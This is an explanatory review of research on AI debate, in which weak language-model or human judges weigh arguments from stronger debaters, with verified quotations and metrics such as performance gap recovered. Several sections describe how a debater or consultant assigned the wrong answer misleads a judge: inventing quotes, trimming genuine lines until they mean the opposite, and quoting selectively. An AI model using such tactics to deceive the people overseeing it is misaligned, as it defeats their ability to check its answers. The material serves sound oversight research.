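# Weak language-model judges and verified evidence in AI debate

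## What is a debate with verified evidence, and who judges it?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks them. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who could not reliably answer it alone, picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. In the most closely studied version with language models, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and a program marks which of their quotations from it are real.

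Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers usually train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell true answers from false ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, training rewards the model for sounding truthful, whether or not it is. Debate is one approach to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways a less capable evaluator can supervise a more capable system. It rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If an equally able opponent exposes each false claim, the judge only has to recognise the flaws the opponent points out.

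Debate is ultimately meant to help human judges, but many experiments use a language model as the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cite lower cost and faster iteration as the reasons. Their study took about five million model calls. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used both kinds of judge. They paid their human judges $35 an hour and could use each story only once because people remember plots, which left 200 usable questions for the human experiments. A model judge doesn't remember earlier debates, so they could reuse the same 400 questions.

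Weak models are also useful as judges because training models through debate would require many verdicts, which a weak model can supply automatically. This approach assumes that the model judge is a fair stand-in for a person, but a model might fall for arguments that a person would see through, or the reverse. Kenton and colleagues list the absence of human judges among the limitations of their study.

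### Debate and consultancy, step by step

In the version that Khan and colleagues ran, the experimenters assign each debater one of two candidate answers to a question. To measure a judge's accuracy, they use two copies of the same model as debaters, with nearly identical prompts that do not reveal which answer is right. In each of three rounds, both debaters write at the same time, seeing only the arguments from earlier rounds. The prompts steer them towards making their case in the first round, with enough background for someone who has not read the story, then attacking the opponent's case in the second and replying to the opponent's attack in the third. Each argument can be up to 150 words long. Each debater also has a private scratchpad for planning, which neither the opponent nor the judge sees. After the third round, the judge reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words long,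 and chooses an answer. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge can also question the debaters between rounds.

Michael and colleagues had run a looser form of this a few months earlier, mainly with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Their judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. The penalty discouraged long debates because, with unlimited rounds, the debaters could eventually quote the entire story and the judge would no longer be at a disadvantage.

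The comparison protocol, *consultancy*, comes from the same study. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues gave their consultants the same three rounds but 300 words a turn, so that the judge would read about as much argument as in a debate. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge does not know when. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with one unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it.

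Consultancy is arguably too easy a baseline to beat. The consultant is assigned the right answer only half the time, and a real assistant would presumably be right more often. Kenton and colleagues concede that this forced 50/50 split probably makes consultancy weak. They would count it as stronger evidence for debate if judges did clearly better with a debate than when answering unaided.

### What the judge lacks

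A judge can be "weak" in two ways. Under *information asymmetry*, the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. Under *capability asymmetry*, the debaters are more capable models than the judge, as when two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, argue before the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. An experiment can have either asymmetry or both.

In the best-known experiments, by Khan and colleagues, the main judge's only disadvantage is that it can't read the text. The judge and the debaters are all GPT-4-Turbo, so with the story the judge would be as well placed as the debaters. Khan and colleagues name this as a limitation. They also tried other judges, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, that were less capable than the debaters and also lacked the text. Newer models have long since replaced all of these.

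Hiding the story from the judge makes it rely on what the debaters provide. A judge that knows as much as the debaters can ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge, in which case the experiment measures very little about debate. Hiding the story also lets experimenters use the most capable model available as the judge, which is useful when weaker models reason poorly about long arguments.

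Kenton and colleagues call hiding the text from the judge artificial, because a superhuman system would probably also surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge. Weighing quotations from a story the judge has not read is different from checking a proof the judge could not have followed alone. The researchers therefore also tested tasks with no hidden text, where the judge and the debaters see the same question and differ only in ability.

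### Stories, questions and a tempting wrong answer

Most of the hidden-text experiments use QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. Hired writers read a whole text, then wrote ten questions about it, each with four answer options. Two groups of readers checked every question. One group read the text without a time limit, while the other had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords, then five seconds to choose an answer. Questions that most of the timed readers answered incorrectly form a subset called HARD.

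This matters for debate because if a keyword search can settle a question, so can a single quotation, which leaves nothing to argue about. Khan and colleagues filtered the questions further, keeping only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, and only those about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Most of these stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s. Since the events are made up and the stories are mostly obscure, a judge has little outside knowledge to draw on.

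The debates use two of the four options: the right answer and the *best distractor*, the wrong option that readers had rated most plausible. A good distractor gives the debater defending it some real lines to quote. It also makes that debater less likely to concede. Developers train language models to be honest, and the models tend to concede when they have to defend an obvious falsehood. A concession reveals the answer to the judge, which raises accuracy without showing that the judge is any good at judging.

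Some earlier studies gave the judge limited access to the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that in the human debates of Parrish and colleagues (2022), the judge could look at the story for a short, fixed time. A judge with this access can check a claim or two directly, which makes those results hard to compare with the later ones.

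### How the quote tool works

A judge who cannot see the story cannot independently tell an honest account of it from an invented one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a debater with the wrong answer could make up a plot in which that answer is correct. The quote tool is meant to limit this.

The debater places the words it wants to quote between quote tags. A program strips the punctuation from both the quotation and the story, converts both to lower case, and looks for the quotation as an unbroken string in the story. It then relabels the tags to mark the quotation as a *verified quote* if it finds a match, or an *unverified quote* if it doesn't. The program does not check words in ordinary quotation marks outside the tags. The model judge's instructions explain all this and tell it to trust only verified quotes. Human judges see verified quotes highlighted in green and unverified ones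 in yellow. From the next round on, the debaters also see the marks, so each can point out an opponent's unverified quotes.

An invented example shows what the marks do. Suppose that a pilot named Marrow refuses to land at a mining station, and the question is why. The right answer is that she has realised the landing beacon is a fake. The distractor is that she has lost her nerve. The story contains this passage:

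> The beacon pulsed every nine seconds, which no company beacon had ever done. "My hands won't do it," Marrow told the inspector. She had rehearsed the lie all morning.

The debaters offer three quotations between them:

| Answer defended | Words in the quote tags | Mark | In the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beacon is a fake (right) | No company beacon had ever pulsed at nine | Verified | Present, and good evidence |
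| She lost her nerve (wrong) | Marrow had not flown since the crash | Unverified | Absent; the debater made it up |
| She lost her nerve (wrong) | My hands won't do it | Verified | Present, but the next sentence calls it a lie |

A judge who follows the instructions discards the line about the crash. The line about her hands is more dangerous because it correctly passes the check but leads towards the wrong answer.

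The mark shows that the quoted words appear in the text in that order. It doesn't show who speaks them, whether the speaker is lying, or whether they are relevant to the question. A debater can even trim a sentence until it means the opposite. If the story read "Nobody on the crew believed she had lost her nerve", the quote "she had lost her nerve" would still be verified. The mark also doesn't show what a debater has left out. When Khan and colleagues read transcripts that had misled human judges, they found consultants quoting lines that seemed to support the wrong answer while avoiding lines that would have refuted it.

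The tool can also be too strict. A debater who changes one word of a genuine sentence, or skips a phrase in the middle, gets the same mark as one who invented the whole quote. An unverified quote is therefore suspicious, but it may not be fabricated.

In a debate, the opponent must challenge a quotation's relevance, supply missing context and point out omissions. In the example, the debater defending the right answer can quote the sentence about the rehearsed lie, and the tool will mark it as verified. Khan and colleagues' prompts encourage this by listing the exposure of misleading quotes among the things that earn a debater credit. In consultancy there is no opponent, so the missing sentence comes up only if the judge asks a question that prompts it. Even with a perfect tool, the judge must discount what the tool could not find and then decide which of the genuine quotations answers the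 question.

Researchers disagree about how far any of this carries over to real oversight. Kenton and colleagues, who used nearly the same tool, suspect that people supervising superhuman systems may have nothing like it. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to rest on checkable evidence, such as trusted publications or experimental data, though they acknowledge that a model may know things it cannot cite. The doubt seems strongest for questions that depend on reasoning, where there is no source text to check a quotation against.

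### Measuring the judge

*Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. With two options, guessing yields 50%. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues average the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer and when the consultant defends the wrong one. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, so its average is also 50%.

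Judge accuracy is compared with two baselines. The *naive baseline* is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the two answers. It need not be 50%, because the right answer may sound more plausible or the story may have been in a model's training data. The *expert baseline* is the accuracy of a judge who can also read the full story. Kenton and colleagues call these conditions "QA without article" and "QA with article". Khan and colleagues measured both baselines for their model judges. For human judges, they measured only the naive baseline and took the expert figure from the readers in Pang and colleagues' study.

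*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between the two baselines that a protocol closes:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{protocol accuracy} - \text{naive accuracy}}{\text{expert accuracy} - \text{naive accuracy}}
$$

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studied strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. The original formula, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates, uses two baselines, the performance of the weak model and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. Khan and colleagues kept the form of the formula but replaced these with the judge's naive and expert baselines, respectively.

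If a judge scores 50% without the story and 90% with it, and debate raises the score without the story to 70%, debate has recovered half of the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the protocol did not improve the judge's score, and a negative PGR means the judge would have done better without the protocol.

PGR can mislead when comparing different judges. Suppose a less able judge also scores 50% without the story but only 75% with it. If debate brings this judge to 70% as well, its PGR is 0.8. The weaker judge has a higher PGR because it had less accuracy to recover, although both judges answered equally many questions correctly. PGR therefore measures how much of the accuracy a particular judge loses without the text is restored by the protocol, and only accuracy shows how often the verdict is right. When no text is hidden, as in experiments where debaters and judge differ only in capability,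 this expert baseline does not exist, and the natural comparison is with the same judge answering unaided.

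## How much does debate help a model judge that cannot see the source?

Debate helps a good deal, though less than seeing the source would. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, a GPT-4-Turbo judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. It scored 54% after reading a consultancy and about 76% after reading a debate. The same model scored 92.5% when it could read the full story.

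### How the debaters arrived at their arguments

For every turn in these debates, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, called the preference model, picked the most persuasive one. This method is called *best-of-16 sampling*. The consultants' arguments went through the same selection.

The quote tool first marks the quotations in each draft. The preference model, which also cannot see the story, then compares the draft with a stock reply from the other side: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." The stock reply is needed because both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument is not yet available. The draft's score is the probability the model gives to its side winning. In an example from Khan and colleagues, one draft scores 99.98% and a weaker one 95.4%. Both easily beat the empty reply, but the method uses the scores only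 to rank the drafts.

The preference model has no information about which answer is right and scores drafts for both answers in the same way, so this selection does not favor true arguments. Because the preference model is a copy of the main judge, the selection favors drafts that this particular judge scores highly.

Khan and colleagues enforced word limits because model judges tend to favour longer arguments. The prompt asked debaters for about 100 words and consultants for about 200, and a program rejected drafts that went over the limit or fell below 70 words for debaters and 140 for consultants. Models often miss a word target, so the researchers generated three candidates for each draft they needed, or 48 per turn. The judge read every transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time, to offset positional bias.

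### What the accuracies mean

| What the GPT-4-Turbo judge had | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 0% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 13% |
| A debate | 75.6% | 62% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 100% |

The last column applies the formula for performance gap recovered. For debate:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{75.6 - 48}{92.5 - 48} = \frac{27.6}{44.5} \approx 0.62
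$$

Khan and colleagues put the figure at 60% on their set of 400 questions, and rounding probably explains the difference. They also compared the protocols on the 47 questions they gave to human judges. Debate beat consultancy on both sets, but the larger set deserves more weight. If questions are independent, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about six percentage points with 47 questions and about two with 400.

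The naive score of 48% suggests that the judge did not remember the stories from its training. Its accuracy above chance in the debates therefore almost certainly came from the debaters.

The debaters are the same model as the judge, so the 92.5% is also roughly how often a debater would be right if it were given the story and asked for the answer. A judge with good reason to trust GPT-4-Turbo would therefore do better to accept its answer than to judge a debate between two copies of it. Debate is meant for cases where the judge has no such reason, and in those cases its results should be compared with the 48%.

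### Weaker judges

Khan and colleagues showed the same transcripts to three less capable judges: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Every judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, but better judges gained more. GPT-4-Turbo recovered the largest share of its gap, even though PGR, if anything, favors a weak judge with little to recover.

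By contrast, more capable judges were hardly more accurate after reading a consultancy, and they recovered a smaller share of the gap. This is probably because a single consultant who quotes selectively gives even a careful judge little evidence to use. The weaker judges also had some help, because GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in all these consultancies and they only read the transcripts.

Khan and colleagues advise other researchers to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, because trivial features of one side's argument easily mislead weaker judges. This is sensible advice for experiments, but the hope was that debate would let a weak judge supervise a strong model, and the weakest of these judges benefited least.

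The 76% is not a ceiling for GPT-4-Turbo either. Khan and colleagues found three ways to improve a judge:

- Taking the majority of three verdicts on the same debate added about four percentage points. Further votes added nothing. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point, presumably because a misleading consultant causes the same mistake each time.
- Putting four example debates with their correct verdicts in the prompt added about six points for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse.
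- Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from Michael and colleagues' human debates brought it level with an untrained Claude 2.1. This worked when the training target was just the correct answer. When the target was the human judge's written reasoning, accuracy fell.

Not all of this carries over to other models. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges up to six examples and found no significant improvement. They also found that asking the judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or made them worse. They suspect that when a weak judge works through the question itself, it pays less attention to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own.

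### More rounds do not help

Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high but did not rise, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round. If debate works because each side exposes the other's false claims, more rounds should have helped, since the debaters can only respond to each other from the second round on. The researchers kept three rounds because that is the minimum for an opening, an attack and a reply.

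Letting a model question the debaters between rounds lowered accuracy for every model judge. Consultancy, by contrast, improved with more rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that the questions made the judge less deferential, since both right and wrong consultants became less convincing as the exchange went on.

The reason longer debates hurt weak judges is less clear. Khan and colleagues infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive over time, partly because its opponent fails to find the best quotations. But GPT-4-Turbo, their preference model, rated drafts for the wrong answer as less convincing in later rounds and drafts for the right answer as more convincing. The two findings may differ because they concern different judges. GPT-4-Turbo can follow a longer exchange, but GPT-3.5-Turbo may not, however good the arguments are.

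Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect. They suggest that pointing out an opponent's flaws may bring no advantage on QuALITY. In a one-round debate with simultaneous turns, neither debater has seen what the other wrote, so the judge compares two cases with quotations attached. If that is enough, much of the gain over the naive baseline comes from having evidence for both answers side by side, and rebuttal contributes little.

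That would be a problem for the theory, which relies on rebuttal. But these debaters were only prompted to debate, and Kenton and colleagues think trained debaters might learn to use the later rounds. Some questions may also be too simple to need them. Testing whether replies correct the judge's mistakes would require questions on which the opening arguments regularly mislead the judge.

### Other texts and other models

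Earlier findings were mixed, so the result with GPT-4-Turbo was not certain in advance. Kenton and colleagues recount that Michael and colleagues had found that debate helped with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. They also write that Ansh Radhakrishnan's progress update from Anthropic, also from 2023, reported promising results on QuALITY with language models as both debaters and judges. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters with reinforcement learning and the judge with supervised training. Khan and colleagues note that these debates lasted a single turn and had no human judges.

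Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran the broadest test, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from early 2024, and they chose the best of four drafts for each turn. Four models served as judges: Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

In three of the nine tasks, which have 384 questions in total, the judge cannot see the article. The first, QuALITY, uses the same selection of questions as Khan and colleagues. The second, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third adapts GPQA, a set of very hard science questions written by experts, and its hidden article is the expert's explanation of the correct answer.

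On these tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone without the article. Gemma did no better with a debate than alone. All four judges, including Gemma, did best when they could read the article themselves instead of relying on two strong debaters to describe it.

QuALITY is the most demanding test of debate among the three tasks, because its plots are invented and its wrong answers are tempting. Earlier researchers had also already used it. Judges may already know the answers to many BoolQ questions, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, so not seeing the article matters less. In the GPQA task, the debater with the wrong answer has to find support in a text written to explain the right one, which presumably makes the debate easier to judge.

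The two studies also differ in how much the judge reads. Khan and colleagues allowed consultants twice as many words per turn as debaters. Kenton and colleagues gave both 150 words, so their judges read about twice as much argument in a debate as in a consultancy. This probably didn't determine how debate compared with consultancy, since cutting both to one turn had no significant effect, but it makes the two studies' consultancy results harder to compare.

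The models in these results have since been replaced by newer ones, and the most recent judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is more than two years old. Within both studies, more capable judges tended to be more accurate, which gives some reason to expect better scores from current models. But the gap between debate and the baselines could change, since a better judge may also do better unaided or with the full text.

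### When no text is hidden

The advantage largely disappears when the judge sees everything that the debaters see. Five of Kenton and colleagues' tasks are of this kind, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Debate still beat consultancy on them, but compared with letting the judge answer alone, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
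|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Gemini 1.5 Pro is as capable as the debaters, so its results are of little use for judging how debate affects weak judges. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most relevant judges, and conclude that debate helps them slightly or not at all. A single p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence. On a ninth task, which asked questions about images, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, and debate again made no significant difference.

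In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had also found that a Claude 2 judge did no better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after reading arguments by GPT-4 than it did alone. They blamed the judge's limited ability to weigh arguments and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

Kenton and colleagues' analysis of 12 failed debates supports that diagnosis. The debates were about logic puzzles, and in each one Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. Kenton and colleagues think training may be part of the cause, because developers tune models to answer questions directly and judging a debate is a less familiar task.

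### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate beat consultancy by almost 22 percentage points, but much of that lead could be an effect of the rule that makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Under that rule, a judge who believed everything it read would score 50%. If the consultant could instead argue for whichever answer it thought was right, the same judge would score about 92.5%, because GPT-4-Turbo picks the right answer that often when it has the story. The judge would then score well above the 76% for debate without being any better at judging.

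Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker presents consultancy as a way to measure progress on debate. But a protocol can beat consultancy and still be less useful than a normal model that is usually right.

The comparison with the naive baseline avoids this problem, and debate also beats that baseline on hidden texts, by about 28 points for GPT-4-Turbo. But the baseline is fairly easy to beat, because almost any genuine information about a story will help a judge who knows nothing about it. Kenton and colleagues propose a more demanding standard for hidden-text tasks, which is whether a judge using debate can do as well as a judge who has the article. Debate did not meet that standard in their experiments.

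Kenton and colleagues also used a version of consultancy in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. They credit this version, *open consultancy*, to a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger. They added *open debate*, in which one debater, the protagonist, chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. The question for training is then whether a weak judge notices when the stronger model makes an honest mistake.

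Kenton and colleagues reused existing conversations for this. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, giving it the article where there was one, and treated its answer as its choice. They then kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had defended that answer. In the debates, they labelled the debater on that side the protagonist. Every debate has a protagonist, so the labelling doesn't change the judge's overall accuracy in debate. Only the consultancy results change, because the filter removes every case in which the model argued against its own choice.

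The model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. The objection is therefore correct about overall accuracy, because debate loses its advantage on these tasks once the consultant argues for what it believes.

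The results look different when split by whether the model had chosen the correct answer. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to be convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. They scored well when it was right only because they tended to agree with it. In open debate, judges agreed with the protagonist somewhat less often than in open consultancy when it was right, but caught its mistakes far more often.

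Which protocol has the higher total then depends on how often the model is right. If *p* is the share of questions on which it chooses correctly, the judge's accuracy is

$$
\text{accuracy} = p \cdot a_{\text{right}} + (1 - p) \cdot a_{\text{wrong}}
$$

where the two values of *a* are the judge's accuracy when the model has chosen rightly and wrongly. Take some invented numbers. In open consultancy, the judge scores 90% when the model is right and 15% when it is wrong. In open debate, it scores 80% and 50%.

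| Share of questions the model gets right | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 81% | 76% |
| 78% | 73% | 73% |
| 71% | 68% | 71% |

When a model is nearly always right, a judge can rarely do better than agreeing with it. In this example, debate overtakes consultancy once the model's accuracy falls to about 78%. The real results fit this pattern less closely. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, the most capable judge was about equally accurate in debate and open consultancy, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

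Total accuracy may also be the wrong thing to compare. If a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, a judge that approves whatever answer the model gives will reinforce the model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues see this risk in training with open consultancy. A judge in open debate would reward fewer wrong answers but would also reject some correct ones. The researchers regard catching the stronger model's errors as perhaps the most important thing for oversight, and debate does much better on that measure.

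Their filter is an imperfect substitute for free choice. The prompts still assigned each model an answer, so no model decided what to defend. The filter captures sincere mistakes, which are probably on the harder questions. Kenton and colleagues offer this as the reason judges did worse with a wrong consultant in the open version than in the original. A model trying to mislead could choose a false answer on an easy question, or pick the falsehood that was easiest to support with genuine quotations. Neither version of consultancy tests that, and open debate doesn't either.

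## Do human judges do better on the same debates?

Human judges did better than the model judges of the time, though debate may not have helped them more than it helped the models. Khan and colleagues gave people and a GPT-4-Turbo judge debates on the same 47 questions. The people chose the right answer 88% of the time and the model about 76%. But people also scored higher than the model without a debate to read, and by one measure that advantage accounts for the whole gap.

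### Early experiments in which arguments did not help

Earlier studies gave little reason to expect that debate would help human judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for whichever of two answers the researchers assigned them. The writers had up to 500 characters for each argument and supported it with one to three short snippets from the story. When a judge picked a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of ten cents if it was right or fifty cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

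The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Unlike the judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, they could look at the full story, but only for 90 seconds. Some had nothing else. Others also had the snippets for both answers, and a third group had the snippets and the arguments. (Each worker rotated through all three conditions, with different questions in each.)

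Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the snippets. Adding the arguments brought no further gain. Across three groups of questions, which Parrish and colleagues sorted by how they had picked the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with the snippets added, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with both snippets and arguments. In a later survey, workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no such difference, and nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them.

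The arguments may have failed because nobody answered them, so a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a second round in which writers attacked the existing arguments. It also used better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 freelancers after a trial, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain if unsure. They were right on 74.8% of questions without any arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The share of wrong answers rose from about 17% to about 21%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The slight rise in wrong answers disappeared when the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly.

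These null results are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Both studies tested what arguments add for a judge who already has the quotations. The snippets came straight from the story, and in the first study judges could click through to the passage, so they could trust the snippets at least as much as a verified quote. Khan and colleagues compared debate with a baseline that had neither debate nor quotations. The nearest equivalent in the first Parrish study compares the story alone with the story plus snippets and arguments, and judges did better with the additions by one to five percentage points in each group of questions. So the quotations, rather than the prose around them, seem to have helped people.

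Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates succeeded where these had failed. The debates could always go on for another round, which discouraged lying. The judges could ask questions. They also could not see the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

Later results count against the first two reasons. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and Kenton and colleagues saw no significant change when they cut the debates from three rounds to one. Both studies used model judges, so people might differ, but Khan and colleagues' human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. The third reason looks the strongest. A judge who can search the story for 90 seconds may learn more from it than from the debate.

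### Debates between people, and between copies of GPT-4

In Michael and colleagues' study, 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Consultants could write twice as much. In 91% of debates, the judge started between 45% and 55% confident in each answer, so the questions themselves gave judges little indication of which answer was correct.

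Judges gave a probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict, and their score was

$$
S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t
$$

where *p* is the final probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who declares the question a toss-up and stops at once scores −1. A judge who reaches 90% confidence in the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25.

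| Who argued | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges beat the toss-up score only in debates between people. In the other sessions, they were right more often than chance, but they lost more points through extra rounds and misplaced confidence than they gained.

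When the debaters and consultants are people, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is only just significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after the researchers allowed for differences between judges). The conditions also started at different times. Data collection began in February 2023, but the researchers added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, by which time the group of participants had changed.

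Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 supplied much less evidence. The two human debaters together quoted 362 characters of new text per round, while two copies of GPT-4 quoted 127. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated GPT-4 much worse at engaging with its opponent's points.

GPT-4 was also a poor liar, which made consultancy look better. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges noticed GPT-4's clumsy lies but never fully trusted it when it was honest. A consultancy score of 80% therefore reflects GPT-4's weakness at deception in 2023 more than the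 quality of the protocol.

The sample was also small. The two-point difference between GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy has a standard error of about six points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from debate.

### How Khan and colleagues chose and trained their judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, an annotation company. In the first week, the recruits judged 24 practice transcripts on easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 transcripts on hard questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as poor, which left 21 judges. These judges spent another hour or two on an exercise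 in estimating their confidence.

The researchers avoided selecting judges by accuracy, because in real oversight nobody would know the right answers. They selected by agreement instead, but later found that this ranked the recruits in nearly the same order as accuracy did, so in effect they had kept the more accurate judges.

The main test lasted four weeks and produced 953 judgements on the 47 questions. Judges read some transcripts after they were complete, and in others they could question the debaters or the consultant between rounds. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both formats, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.048. Overall, they were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

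The debate result held across a series of smaller experiments with different questions, prompts and word limits. When judges read finished debates between GPT-4 models, their accuracy was between 86% and 92% every time, and it was higher with debate than with consultancy wherever the researchers tested both.

The first of those experiments used the same long-context GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, with no selection among drafts. So the stronger debaters in the main test cannot fully explain why Khan and colleagues found a benefit and Michael and colleagues did not. The prompts, debate format and judges also differed between the two studies.

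### How far ahead are people?

| What the judge had | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 |
| A debate | 88% | 76% | 12 |

People were 12 points more accurate than the model, both without a debate and after one. Each gained about 28 points from the debate. On these figures, people are better at answering the questions but do not benefit more from a debate.

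That comparison is a little unfair to people, who started closer to the top and had less room to improve. Performance gap recovered takes this into account, but the expert baseline for people is the 89% that Khan and colleagues borrowed from Pang and colleagues. With that ceiling, people recovered almost everything:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{88 - 60}{89 - 60} = \frac{28}{29} \approx 0.97
$$

The true ceiling is probably higher than 89%. That figure covers the whole HARD subset, while Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they treat it as a lower bound. If people with the story would score 100%, the recovered share falls to 28/40, or 70%. Michael and colleagues, who filtered their questions in a similar way, estimated a ceiling of 92.5% after asking debaters who had read the story how defensible each official answer was. (GPT-4-Turbo happens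 to have the same score with the full story.) With that ceiling, people recovered 86% of the gap.

The naive baseline is just as uncertain, because the 60% comes from a separate test on 24 other questions. That test collected about 20 judgements per question, so chance variation between judges matters little, but the choice of questions matters a good deal. If three of the 24 were easy enough that 90% of people guessed them correctly instead of 50%, the average would rise by five points. The table below shows how the human result changes if the true baseline on the 47 test questions was 50% or 70%. Only the middle column uses the measured 60%.

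| Accuracy with the full story | Naive baseline 50% | Naive baseline 60% | Naive baseline 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| 92.5% | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| 100% | 76% | 70% | 60% |

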